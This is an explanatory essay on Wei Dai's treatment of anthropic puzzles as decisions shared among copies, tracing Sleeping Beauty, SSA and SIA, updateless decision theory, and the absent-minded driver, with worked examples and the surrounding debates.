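# Wei Dai's treatment of anthropic puzzles as decisions shared among copies

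## From "which observer am I?" to "what should we all choose?"

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that you exist as an observer, or from not knowing which observer you are. For example, intelligent life evolved on Earth, but people can infer little from that about how often it evolves elsewhere, since anyone who asks the question must come from a planet where it did. Philosophers have proposed general rules for such reasoning, but the rules conflict in harder cases.

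In 2001 Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, proposed a way to avoid the disagreement. You ask what to choose, given that everyone in your position will choose the same, instead of working out how likely you are to be any particular observer. Dai kept developing the idea, and it led him to updateless decision theory (UDT), which he published in August 2009.

### Sleeping Beauty and two rules for answering it

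The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan in advance, but she can't tell which day it is when she wakes. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads? The philosopher Adam Elga answered 1/3 in 2000, and David Lewis answered 1/2 a year later. Their supporters are called thirders and halfers.

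Beauty does not know how the coin fell, which is a fact about the world. If it fell tails, she also does not know whether today is Monday or Tuesday, and she could not work this out even from a complete history of the experiment. This second kind of uncertainty, about who, where or when you are in a world, is called indexical uncertainty.

Halfers usually rely on the self-sampling assumption (SSA). In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom states it as the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from a set of observers called your reference class. If Beauty's class contains only her own wakings in the experiment, SSA leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once whichever way the coin fell. It splits the other half, for tails, evenly between Monday and Tuesday.

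Thirders rely on the self-indication assumption (SIA), by which your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, other things equal. Tails brings two wakings and heads brings one, so tails becomes twice as likely as heads. Each of the three possible wakings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails) then has a probability of 1/3. According to *Self-Indication Assumption*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Dennis Dieks devised the assumption in 1992 to rebut the Doomsday argument, which infers from a person's place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. Bostrom gave the name SIA only to the rule favouring hypotheses with more observers, but later writers mostly use it for that rule combined with random sampling.

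SSA gives no answer until someone has fixed the reference class, and Bostrom showed that the choice of class can change the answer. He imagined a machine that always creates a man in Room 1 and, if a coin lands heads, also puts something in Room 2. You know you are the man in Room 1. If the thing in Room 2 would be another man, SSA sets your confidence in heads at 1/3, because on heads you had only an even chance of finding yourself in Room 1. If it would be a rock, the answer is 1/2, since you could not have been a rock. It is hard to say which figure applies if it would be a gifted chimpanzee, or a person who cannot follow the reasoning.

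Beauty's own answer shifts in the same way. Counting moments of experience rather than whole observers, Bostrom got 1/2 when her class holds only the wakings she cannot tell apart, and 2/5 when it also holds her other waking moments before and during the experiment. The answer approaches 1/3 when the class also includes a great many outsiders. Thirders avoid this problem because, as Armstrong (2011) pointed out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, SIA gives the same answer for every reference class large enough to include everyone you might be. A drawback of SIA is that it makes Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher almost certain of whichever of two cosmological theories predicts more observers, before anyone has run an experiment.

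### Dai's proposal of February 2001

Dai ran the everything-list, a mailing list whose members discussed the idea that all possible universes exist. If they do, you have countless near-duplicates, and a theory of everything has little practical use until you know how to reason about which of them you are. In *no need for anthropic reasoning* (15 February 2001), Dai called the choice of reference class a serious problem and suggested that people might not need to solve it.

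His example was an oracle that is not sentient. Most proposals would leave such a machine out of the reference class, so it could not treat itself as a randomly chosen observer. It could still make use of a theory of everything. Its builders have given it a goal, for example to maximise some definition of social welfare, and it serves the goal by answering questions that people send in. For each question it goes through three steps:

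1. It simulates all possible worlds and searches them for instances of itself that are about to answer the same question. It keeps those with significant measure, that is, with enough weight in the whole collection of worlds to matter.
2. For every possible answer, it estimates the consequences across all the worlds if all of those instances were to give that answer.
3. It gives the answer with the best consequences by the standard of its goal.

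Dai then argued that sentient beings can do the same. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin that has already landed. It landed heads in some worlds and tails in others, and both kinds of world contain instances of you that you cannot tell apart from the inside. You can compare what happens if all of them accept with what happens if all of them refuse, without having to ask how probable heads is.

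The procedure needs no reference class because it never treats anyone as a random draw. SSA requires a list of the observers you might have been, so someone has to decide whether chimpanzees belong on it. The oracle needs only a list of the places where its answer will be produced, and a chimpanzee is on that list only if it is running the oracle's procedure. Other beings matter only because the consequences affect them, and the oracle's goal already determines how much each of them counts. We still have to decide which systems count as instances of you. Exact duplicates clearly do, but the answer is unclear for people who merely think along similar lines, and Dai's short message did not discuss the question.

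### A ticket on tails

A small bet illustrates the method. The example does not come from Dai's message, though Armstrong later analysed the same bet. Each time Beauty wakes, she may buy a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She cannot tell her wakings apart, so whatever she decides at one she decides at all of them. This leaves her two policies to compare, always buying and never buying, and never buying earns her nothing.

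Suppose first that every purchase counts. If the coin landed heads, she buys once and loses *x*. If it landed tails, she buys twice and gains 1 − *x* each time. The coin is fair, so the policy of buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

and she breaks even at *x* = 2/3.

Now suppose that only one purchase counts, perhaps because the experimenters cancel the Tuesday ticket and refund it. Buying is then worth

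½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and she breaks even at *x* = 1/2. At a price of 0.60 the policy of buying earns her 0.10 on average under the first arrangement and loses her 0.10 under the second.

These break-even prices are the thirder's and the halfer's probabilities for tails. Yet the only probability in either calculation is the coin's 1/2, which halfers and thirders both accept for anyone outside the experiment. Neither calculation uses a probability of heads given that she is awake now. The gap between 2/3 and 1/2 comes entirely from how many purchases count.

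### Mallah's objections

Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, replied the next day. He granted that Dai had "a point in a way" but raised two main difficulties.

Mallah wrote that settling the coin bet requires knowing which has the greater measure, the kind of thought that follows seeing heads or the kind that follows seeing tails. He divided the measure of one kind by the total and called the result the effective probability, because it functions roughly as a probability in decisions. He also held that any reasonable goal depends on how much conscious thought of various kinds there is. If so, the oracle would have to identify and measure conscious thoughts before it could apply its goal, which would bring back part of the reference class problem.

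Mallah was right that weights remain. Dai's first step refers to measure, and the ticket calculation gives each outcome of the coin a weight of 1/2. But the method does not divide by a total. When both tails purchases count, buying is worth 1 − 3*x*/2. The three wakings have a weight of 1/2 each, and dividing by their total of 3/2 gives 2/3 − *x*, which is what a thirder expects from a single ticket. Dividing the value of every option by the same positive number cannot change which option is best, so here Mallah's effective probability and Dai's procedure always agree. They can disagree when only one tails purchase counts. The number of wakings is the same, so the effective probability of tails is still 2/3, but a Beauty who paid up to that price for each ticket would lose money on average at 0.60.

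Mallah's other objection was that decision theory is about how to maximise a utility function, while people use anthropic reasoning when they want information. Someone who asks whether the coin landed heads may not be deciding on a bet.

Dai answered both on 17 February. He held that a person can care about any property of the whole structure of computation, conscious or not, and that no goal is unreasonable unless it is ill-defined, self-defeating or contradictory. Which thoughts to count then depends on a person's goals rather than on the theory, and Dai thought nobody could contest that choice on purely objective grounds. He also denied that finding out can be separated from deciding, writing, "Anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory". Without a decision theory, he argued, nothing constrains how you reason, and if a belief has no effect on your actions, you might as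 well believe anything.

### Whether beliefs must bear on decisions

That reply conflicts with the ordinary view that a belief is true or false whether or not anyone acts on it. If Beauty thinks that today is Monday, she is right or wrong even if she does nothing all day.

Dai defended his position years later in the comments under *Eliezer's Anthropic Trilemma*, a post by Katja Grace, who specialised in anthropic reasoning. He quoted his 2001 message and added that beliefs should "pay rent in decision making". Grace asked whether he meant that beliefs must lead to decisions that seem reasonable, or only that they must lead to some decisions. Dai proposed starting with the weaker requirement, but thought that anyone whose theory of anthropic belief led only to unreasonable decisions would surely look for another. Grace found it troubling for a belief to have no consequences for any conceivable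 decision, "though as far as I know, not fatal". She also doubted that her intuitions about what to do were more reliable than her knowledge of probability and logic. She offered Bayesian conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, as a constraint on belief that doesn't depend on action. Dai replied that the rule needs a justification, and that it is appropriate only under conditions that fail where there is indexical uncertainty. Grace answered that bad results from combining the rule with a poor decision theory are weak evidence about the rule.

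Grace's position is stronger than the claim that nothing constrains belief, because her post does anthropic reasoning without any bet. In one case, experimenters hold a lottery with even odds, then make four copies of you if you win but leave you single if you lose. She argued that beforehand you should expect to win with probability 1/2, while a person who wakes up afterwards and does not know the result should be 80% confident of having won. She reconciled the two figures by checking them against the laws of probability and noticing that "you" refers to different people before and after the copying.

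But the laws of probability do not settle whether Beauty should answer 1/2 or 1/3, since halfers and thirders can each be consistent. Accuracy does not settle it either. Suppose Beauty states a probability *p* for heads at every waking, and a scorer penalises her by the square of its distance from the truth. If the scorer adds up the penalties over all wakings, her expected penalty is ½(1 − *p*)² + ½ × 2*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 1/3. If the scorer averages them within each run of the experiment, it is ½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 1/2. Armstrong made the same observation about long-run frequencies, where the answer depends on whether you count the times Beauty was right or the trials in which she was right. So even a person who cares only about truth has to choose whether to count a tails run once or twice, just as the buyer of tickets does.

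Decisions are no better at picking out the right belief, which is a problem for Dai's hope of using them as a test. What a bettor will pay depends on her decision theory as well as her probability. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what your choice is evidence for, such as the same choice at Beauty's other waking. When both tickets count, a thirder who follows causal decision theory pays up to 2/3, and so does a halfer who follows evidential decision theory and reckons that on tails she is buying twice. A thirder who reckons the same way counts the second waking twice and pays up to 4/5. Vincent Conitzer reported in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) that betting arguments generally favour thirders, but that some philosophers think a halfer can resist them by adopting evidential decision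 theory. He also discussed a more complex game that Shaw designed in 2013. Shaw argued that, under either decision theory, the halfer decides correctly in this game and the thirder does not.

If behaviour fixes only the combination of a probability and a decision theory, someone in Grace's position will say that decisions are a poor way to discover what to believe. Dai drew the opposite lesson, keeping the decision and dropping the separate question of belief.

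### The order of events

According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai kept returning to the subject after the exchange with Mallah. In the summer of 2002 he sent the everything-list several messages about it, including "self-sampling assumption is incorrect" (14 June), "a framework for multiverse decision theory" (11 August) and "SIA and the presumptuous philosopher" (13 August). He took up indexical uncertainty on LessWrong on 7 June 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted there on 13 August 2009, introduced UDT. A UDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that is best across all worlds by their prior weights, without first conditioning on what it observes. In a later comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai wrote that anthropic reasoning was his original reason for thinking in the "updateless" direction.

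Dai applied UDT to anthropic puzzles on 3 September 2009 and wrote about a related problem, the absent-minded driver, on 16 September. On 23 September, almost six weeks after UDT appeared, Stuart Armstrong posted "Anthropic reasoning and correlated decision making" on LessWrong. It proposed a rival rule for agents whose choices are bound to match, and Dai was among its critics.

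## Choosing as one copy or for all copies

Dai's 2001 oracle picks one answer for all its instances, so its choice determines what each of them does. In game theory, each copy is instead a separate player who takes the others' choices as given and looks for the best reply to them. Dai began the summer of 2002 with the oracle's model, then switched to the game-theoretic one because he had found a case in which the two lead to different choices.

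### Dai's argument against SSA

In *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, dated 14 June, Dai (2002) argued that SSA rules out a reasonable preference. In his thought experiment, experimenters run four copies of you, A1, A2, B1 and B2, on identical computers and ask each to guess the millionth binary digit of pi. They show A1 and A2 the correct digit and B1 and B2 the wrong one, but no copy knows which of the four it is. A1, B1 and B2 each get a very pleasant experience, E1, for a correct guess, while A2 gets a slightly less pleasant one, E2. The experimenters halt any copy that guesses wrong.

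If every copy repeats the digit on its screen, A1 and A2 are right, and the result is one E1 and one E2. If every copy gives the opposite digit, B1 and B2 are right, and the result is two E1s. A copy who reasons by SSA gives each identity a probability of ¼, so repeating the digit has an expected utility of ¼U(E1) + ¼U(E2), and giving the opposite digit has an expected utility of ½U(E1). Since E1 is better than E2, giving the opposite digit always has the higher expected utility. But someone might prefer her copies to have two different experiences. Dai proposed that you consider yourself to be all four copies "simultaneously" and compare the two pairs of experiences as wholes.

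Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, doubted that such a preference is rational. He argued that nobody should prefer an even chance of E1 or E2 to the certainty of E1, and he saw no relevant difference between that lottery and two copies who can never affect each other. He thought the values of the copies' experiences should add up. Dai agreed about the lottery but not about the copies. He replied that a second unit of a good is usually worth less than the first, and he saw no reason why the experiences of copies could not work the same way. On 27 June, however, Dai withdrew his claim about SSA and wrote that he had probably been using SSA incorrectly.

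### The television and the stereo

In *SSA and game theory* (15 July 2002), Dai explained that he had left out game theory, which he thought necessary whenever several people's decisions interact, even if those people are copies with the same preferences. He illustrated this with a smaller game in which A and B are copies of a person S, and both want S to do well. Each chooses option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy it is. S wins a good television if A chooses option 1, or a worse one if A chooses option 2. S also wins a stereo if B chooses option 1, or a good television if B chooses option 2.

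S would rather have the good television than the worse one, and either of them rather than the stereo, but likes a television with a stereo better than two televisions. Dai gave no numbers. Suppose that the prizes on their own are worth 10, 8 and 6 to S, and that the pairs have these values:

| A chooses | B chooses | S wins | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | good television and stereo | 16 |
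| 1 | 2 | two good televisions | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | worse television and stereo | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | worse television and good television | 11 |

Under the method of 14 June, each copy counts only the prize won by its own choice. Option 1 wins the good television or the stereo with equal probability, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. Option 2 wins the worse television or the good one with equal probability, which is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Both copies therefore choose option 2, and S gets a pair worth 11 when a pair worth 16 was available.

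A copy who chooses for both compares 16 with 11 and takes option 1. Dai showed that SSA can reach the same answer if each copy values the whole pair and asks what the other will do. Say you expect the other copy to choose option 1. If you do the same, S gets 16. If you switch to option 2, you are equally likely to be A, so that S gets 14, or B, so that S gets 12, and the average is 13. Neither copy gains by switching alone, so both choosing option 1 is a Nash equilibrium. (Dai's message twice names option 2 where he meant option 1, a slip he corrected two days later.)

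With these values, it is not an equilibrium for both copies to choose option 2, because a copy who switches alone raises the expected value from 11 to 13. But suppose the stereo does not work with the worse television, so that this pair is worth only 9. Switching alone from option 2 then gives an expected value of ½ × 12 + ½ × 9 = 10.5, which is less than 11, so both outcomes in which the copies match are equilibria. Dai's answer was that the copies can coordinate on the better one, either by agreeing beforehand or implicitly. A copy who chooses for both avoids this problem because she compares only those two outcomes.

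### The amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma

The same message contains the case that turned Dai against choosing for everyone. Two prisoners, A and B, can each cooperate or defect. Each serves 5 years if both defect and 1 year if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector serves 3 months and the other serves 10 years. The prisoners have lost their memories, and neither knows whether he is A or B.

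A prisoner who considers himself to be both A and B compares 1 year each with 5 years each and cooperates. A prisoner who takes the other's choice as given defects, because defecting cuts his own sentence from 1 year to 3 months if the other cooperates, and from 10 years to 5 if the other defects. These figures are the same for A and B, so not knowing which prisoner he is makes no difference, and Dai thought that amnesia therefore ought not to change anyone's behaviour. Treating yourself as both players would make you cooperate when you had forgotten your name and defect once you were told it, and Dai took this as evidence against that way of thinking.

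The disagreement depends on each prisoner caring only about his own sentence. If both cared about their combined sentence, it would be 2 years if they both cooperated and 10¼ if only one defected, so a prisoner who expected the other to cooperate would cooperate too. The copies in the television game also share a goal, which is why option 1 is the best choice under both models.

Finney (2002) replied on 17 July that Dai's analysis cannot apply to exact copies. Suppose A and B are deterministic programs in identical states, including the state of any random number generator. Testing for an equilibrium means considering what happens if one switches while the other does not, which is physically impossible for these programs. Finney compared the other player to a reflection in a mirror, which cannot move differently from the person in front of it. Only two of the four outcomes can occur, and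 mutual cooperation is the better of them.

The next day, Dai accepted that identical deterministic computations need no game theory and that each should consider itself to be both. He kept his analysis of the prisoners, who in his story were different people with temporary amnesia and so could not be identical computations. He also applied the concession to Finney's version of Newcomb's problem, in which an experimenter puts money in a closed box only after predicting that the subject will take that box and leave a second one. The subject is a deterministic program, and the experimenter predicts its choice by running it once in advance. Finney suggested that the subject should assign a 50% chance to being in the advance run, where its choice affects what goes into the box. Dai answered that the subject should think of itself as both runs, so its choice affects the money with probability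 1.

Finney had also asked about a person who knows that she will be copied and that her copies will play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai thought it would be rational for her to commit both copies to cooperating if she could, even if they would not care about each other afterwards. UDT later removed the need for the commitment.

### Testing a strategy as an equilibrium

In August 2002 Dai proposed a general framework for decisions in a multiverse. He kept the game-theoretic model because the people you might be can have different goals. You suppose that everyone you might be follows a candidate strategy. For each alternative, you work out what would happen if only one of them switched to it while the rest kept to the candidate. You weight each result by three probabilities: that a given description of the whole multiverse is true, that you are at a given place in it, and that a given account of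 the consequences is correct. The candidate is an equilibrium if no alternative has a higher expected utility.

Dai noticed that the probability of being at a place is always multiplied by the utility of the outcome for whoever is there, so you can raise one and lower the other in proportion without changing any decision. Someone who gives two places a probability of ½ each will behave exactly like someone who gives them ¼ and ¾ but whose utilities are twice as large at the first place and two-thirds as large at the second. Dai concluded that you can't say what the location probabilities should be without also saying what the utilities should be. He still thought that deciding as one copy was equivalent to deciding as all of them when game theory makes no difference, but he preferred deciding as one copy because he considered it more general.

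### The axiom of independence

Dai returned to location probabilities in a June 2009 LessWrong post, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, where he argued that they do not fit standard expected utility theory. That theory lets you value the consequences of a choice separately in each possible state of the world, then add up the values weighted by probability. This relies on the axiom of independence, which holds that you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a gamble giving A with probability *p* and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. The axiom is plausible when *p* is a probability about the world. Only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others should not affect your preference between A and B in this one.

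When *p* is the probability of being at one place rather than another, both places are real. Events at one can affect events at the other, or affect how much you care about them. In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you press C.

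To see how this breaks the axiom, suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and you have no idea which. Pressing A and pressing B each succeed with probability ½, so receiving vaccine A and receiving vaccine B look equally good. By the axiom, an even chance of receiving either should be no better than receiving vaccine A for certain. Button C gives you exactly that even chance, since you may be the original or the clone, yet it is certain to succeed.

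The consequence "I receive vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what the other copy receives. Dai considered replacing it with a consequence for both copies, such as "we both receive vaccine A". This can have a utility, but that utility is the same whichever copy you are, so the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision. He thought that until some wider decision theory gives such probabilities a meaning, it is not completely clear what people are arguing about in Sleeping Beauty.

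The example is a good answer to Finney's claim that the values of separate outcomes must add up, because the copies never interact and yet a second dose of the same vaccine is worth less than a dose of the other. The argument does less damage to the 2002 framework, which already valued whole outcomes. If you expect the other copy to press C, pressing C is certain to succeed. Pressing A is certain to succeed if you are the original but succeeds only half the time if you are the clone, or ¾ of the time overall. C therefore passes the equilibrium test, and the calculation still uses the probability of being the original. That probability becomes unnecessary only if you assume, as Dai now did, that when you press A the other copy presses A too.

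In the comments, Vladimir Nesov suggested comparing whole strategies rather than single actions, so that there is "only one global decision" and each copy carries out its part.

### Updateless decision theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory*, two months later, puts the reader in the position of an AI's decision procedure, S. S receives an input X, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai represented each possible world as a program that calls S at some points as it runs. Every program that calls S with input X receives Y, so the consequences of choosing Y are whatever then happens in those programs.

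The designers give S a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over their possible histories E1, E2, E3 and so on. For each output Y, a component that Dai called a "mathematical intuition" supplies a probability, P_Y, for every combination of histories. S returns the output with the largest value of

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all combinations of histories. If the AI's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, it can use a fixed weight for each program and a separate utility for each history.

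Modeling Beauty's choice to buy a ticket on tails takes two programs, each with a weight of ½. The heads program calls S once with the experience of waking as input, and the tails program calls it twice with the same input. The sum for "buy" is then the same as in the earlier calculation where every purchase counts.

S never uses X to revise the weights. It can ignore any program that its output does not affect, but it does not set that program's probability to zero. Dai illustrated this with a problem called Counterfactual Mugging. Omega, a hypothetical being that predicts choices reliably, tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the AI for $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Suppose the AI starts with $100 and Omega is never wrong. An AI that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that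 refuses always ends with $100. A UDT agent therefore pays even after it has seen heads. One commenter on Dai's June post had objected to this answer when the problem came up there, arguing that the game is over by then and that paying cannot earn money in a branch that did not happen.

In many problems, not updating makes no difference. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The AI states a probability of red before each draw and receives a logarithmic score for its predictions. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, such as 4/9 after one red draw, which is the same probability that ordinary conditioning gives.

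UDT brings back the oracle's model of choice. S looks for every place where a world program calls it with X and picks one output for all of them, and the sum contains no probability of being at one place rather than another. This comparison is an interpretation, since Dai introduced UDT as a synthesis of ideas from LessWrong and a few of his own, and did not mention his 2002 change of mind. But later accounts fit it. The LessWrong user cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, encouraged readers to think of themselves as all of their copies at once.

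UDT also leaves out the kind of selfishness that divided the two models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its utility function ranks histories of the world, and "I serve a short sentence" doesn't describe a history without specifying who "I" is. The function could count only A's sentence, but then the agent in B's cell would also care only about A's sentence. Two identical UDT agents with this function would still cooperate, because they make the same choice, and A serves 1 year if both cooperate and 5 if both defect.

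### Copies with different inputs

In February 2010 Dai reported a fault in the theory. In his example, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. They get $10 each if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

The copies run the same procedure S on different inputs, so copy 1 has to consider what its choice implies about the output of S on input 2. Suppose that choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, so both options appear to earn nothing, which is wrong. Suppose instead that choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, and choosing B implies that it chooses A. Both options now appear to earn $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But the other copy can reason the same way and also choose A, and then neither gets anything.

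Dai's repair, known as UDT1.1, has the agent set its input aside at first. It lists every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement, finds the best one, and only then looks up its own input. There are four mappings here:

- Both copies choose A.
- Both copies choose B.
- Copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.
- Copy 1 chooses B and copy 2 chooses A.

The last two both earn $10 for each copy. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way, and each then plays its own part in the chosen mapping. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the new rule as a choice of the mapping *f* that maximises

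EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) U(E),

where M(*f*, E) is the probability of the combined history E if the agent implements *f*. The input does not appear in the formula, so an agent can do the whole calculation once and reuse the result.

The fault can also cost an agent money when its options are unequal. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it that sees the other side of the coin chooses differently. An agent using the original UDT may take $10 if its prior beliefs lead it to expect the simulation to do so too. An agent using UDT1.1 compares the mappings and always takes $20. The television game's two equilibria posed the same difficulty in 2002, and Dai left the copies to coordinate somehow. UDT1.1 is a procedure for coordinating, but it works only for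 agents with the same code and preferences.

### Programs that are similar but not identical

Dai's original post allowed for other procedures whose output depends logically on that of S. Such a procedure might return the same answer as S for all inputs or only for some. This relation is called a logical correlation, and a UDT agent must take it into account because its choice has consequences wherever a correlated procedure runs. Dai left detecting these correlations to the agent's mathematical intuition and called handling such uncertainty an open problem. According to LessWrong, nobody has yet properly formalised it.

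*Logical Correlation*, a post on the same site, uses a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins to illustrate the difficulty. If one twin's fingernail is slightly longer, their reasoning is no longer exactly identical, but it is still reasonable for them to cooperate. A program that gives the same answer for entirely different reasons seems much less closely tied to your choice. The post's first attempt at a measure compares two programs' outputs, then their internal states step by step, working back from the end. But it rates a program as very different from its mirror image, which does the same thing but moves left in memory wherever the original moves right. A more elaborate version compares how much each memory cell contributes to the output, but still fails for two programs that compute the halves of an answer in opposite orders. One commenter thought the whole approach mistaken, since programs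 rarely control each other and can instead coordinate by both following the output of a third program.

Dai's amnesiac prisoners, who are different people but may reason alike, show how much the missing measure matters. Let *q* be the probability that the other prisoner's choice matches yours, whichever you make. Cooperating brings an expected sentence of *q* + 10(1 − *q*) years, and defecting brings 5*q* + ¼(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better only when *q* is above about 0.71. For exact copies, *q* is 1. If the prisoners' choices are unrelated, your choice is no evidence about the other's, so *q* gives no reason to cooperate. There is no agreed way to calculate *q* for two strangers with similar habits of thought.

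## The absent-minded driver and Armstrong's rule for correlated decisions

A person who faces the same choice twice, without remembering the first time, can expect to reason the same way both times, whereas two strangers may not reason alike. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein built the absent-minded driver problem around such a person in 1997. Unlike in Sleeping Beauty, the person's choice affects how many times they will face it. Dai and Armstrong both posted about the problem in September 2009.

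### The driver's plan

A driver on his way home will pass two motorway exits that look the same. The first leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. When he sees an exit, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. He therefore cannot plan to continue once and then leave. He can only choose a probability *p* of continuing and apply it at every exit he reaches, for example by tossing a biased coin.

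He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always leaving. Choosing 2/3 is planning-optimal, meaning that, judged before the problem starts, it is the best rule to follow at every decision point.

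Now suppose that he has reached an exit. He always sees the first exit and sees the second with probability *p*, so SIA gives him a probability of 1/(1 + *p*) of being at the first and *p*/(1 + *p*) of being at the second. From the first exit his policy is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², and from the second it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. The weighted average is

[(4*p* − 3*p*²) + *p*(4 − 3*p*)] / (1 + *p*) = (8*p* − 6*p*²) / (1 + *p*).

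This reaches its maximum of about 1.67 when *p* is about 0.53. But a driver who uses 0.53 on every trip earns only about 1.28 per trip, less than the plan's 4/3.

The formula averages over the exits he sees instead of over his trips. In 900 trips at *p* = 2/3, he ends up in the dangerous area 300 times, at home 200 times and at the motel 400 times. His payoffs total 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. He sees 1,500 exits. He passes both exits on every trip that earns anything, so those payoffs count twice, and the average per exit is 2,400/1,500, or 1.6. The trips that end in the dangerous area earn nothing and count only once. The formula therefore understates how much he loses by leaving at the first exit, and he leaves too often. As a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, the formula does give the right odds for bets offered separately at each exit. The same was true of Beauty's tickets when every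 purchase counted.

### Choosing at one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that the driver has different things to consider before the trip and during it, but denied that this creates a paradox. In their analysis, a driver at an exit controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Let *b* be the probability of continuing that he chooses now, and *c* the probability that he expects to use at the other exit. His expected payoff is

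(4*b* − 6*bc* + 4*c*) / (1 + *c*).

If *c* is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should leave for certain. He also knows that he will reason the same way at both exits, so *b* must equal *c*. Only 2/3 meets both conditions. They called such a choice action-optimal. Dai's August 2002 framework uses the same kind of equilibrium test.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to this answer in *The Absentminded Driver* (2008). When *c* is 2/3, every value of *b* has the same expected payoff of 8/5. Schwarz argued that the driver then has no reason to prefer 2/3, so it is hard to see how he can be sure of using it at the other exit. The two conditions also do not rank the other coins for a driver without one of the right bias.

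Dai also objected that an action-optimal choice need not be planning-optimal, although a planning-optimal choice is always action-optimal if the driver can randomise. If the driver cannot randomise, no choice is action-optimal in this problem, even though the best plan is to continue. Dai asked why the driver should not remember or recompute the plan at each exit and carry it out. UDT does this. The world program calls the agent's procedure at each exit with a random string as input, and the procedure returns "exit" for one-third of the possible strings.

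Dai conceded that this answer "doesn't seem very satisfying" epistemically, because UDT never computes or uses the probability of being at the first exit. He guessed that economists had passed over the simple answer partly because that probability seems like it should matter. He also thought they wanted a theory for humans, who cannot rewrite their own decision procedures as an AI can.

### Twenty copies in coloured rooms

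Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had posted a related puzzle there on 8 September. An experimenter makes 20 copies of you and uses a binary digit of pi that you do not know as a coin toss. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones. On tails, the numbers are reversed. The experimenter then asks the copies in green rooms whether to pay each of them $1 and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The deal goes ahead only if all the copies asked say yes. You care about all 20 copies equally.

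The deal brings in 18 − 6 = $12 on heads and loses 54 − 2 = $52 on tails. Beforehand, it is worth

½ × 12 + ½ × (−52) = −$20,

so you want your copies to refuse. But a copy who wakes in a green room is 90% confident of heads, because nine times as many copies wake in green rooms on heads as on tails. To her the deal seems to be worth

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = +$5.60,

and she accepts. Yudkowsky concluded that agents who update on anthropic evidence would modify themselves to stop doing so. He had first suspected that the trouble came from caring about a varying number of copies, but the puzzle also works for an agent who wants only paperclips. If the deal creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, it is worth −1 paperclip beforehand and seems to be worth +0.6 in a green room.

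The commenter Psy-Kosh doubted that the puzzle was about anthropic reasoning. In *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, he replaced the copies with 20 ordinary people who each draw a marble from the same bucket. The bucket holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green must answer the experimenter's question. Someone who draws green should clearly be 90% confident that most marbles were green, yet the same conflict with the earlier plan appears. The 90% is hard to fault, so the mistake must lie in how people use it. If most marbles were green, 18 people each treat the whole $12 gain as the result of their own answer, but if most were red, only 2 people each treat the $52 loss that way.

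### The correlated decision principle

Bostrom had suggested to Yudkowsky that a copy might count herself as only 1/18 responsible for the result on heads and 1/2 responsible for the result on tails. Armstrong developed this into the correlated decision principle (CDP), which he posted on 23 September. The CDP covers groups of *N* people whose decisions are perfectly correlated. Each member is to reason as though a dictator, picked at random from the group, decided for everyone and the other decisions were ignored, so her own decision counts with probability 1/*N*.

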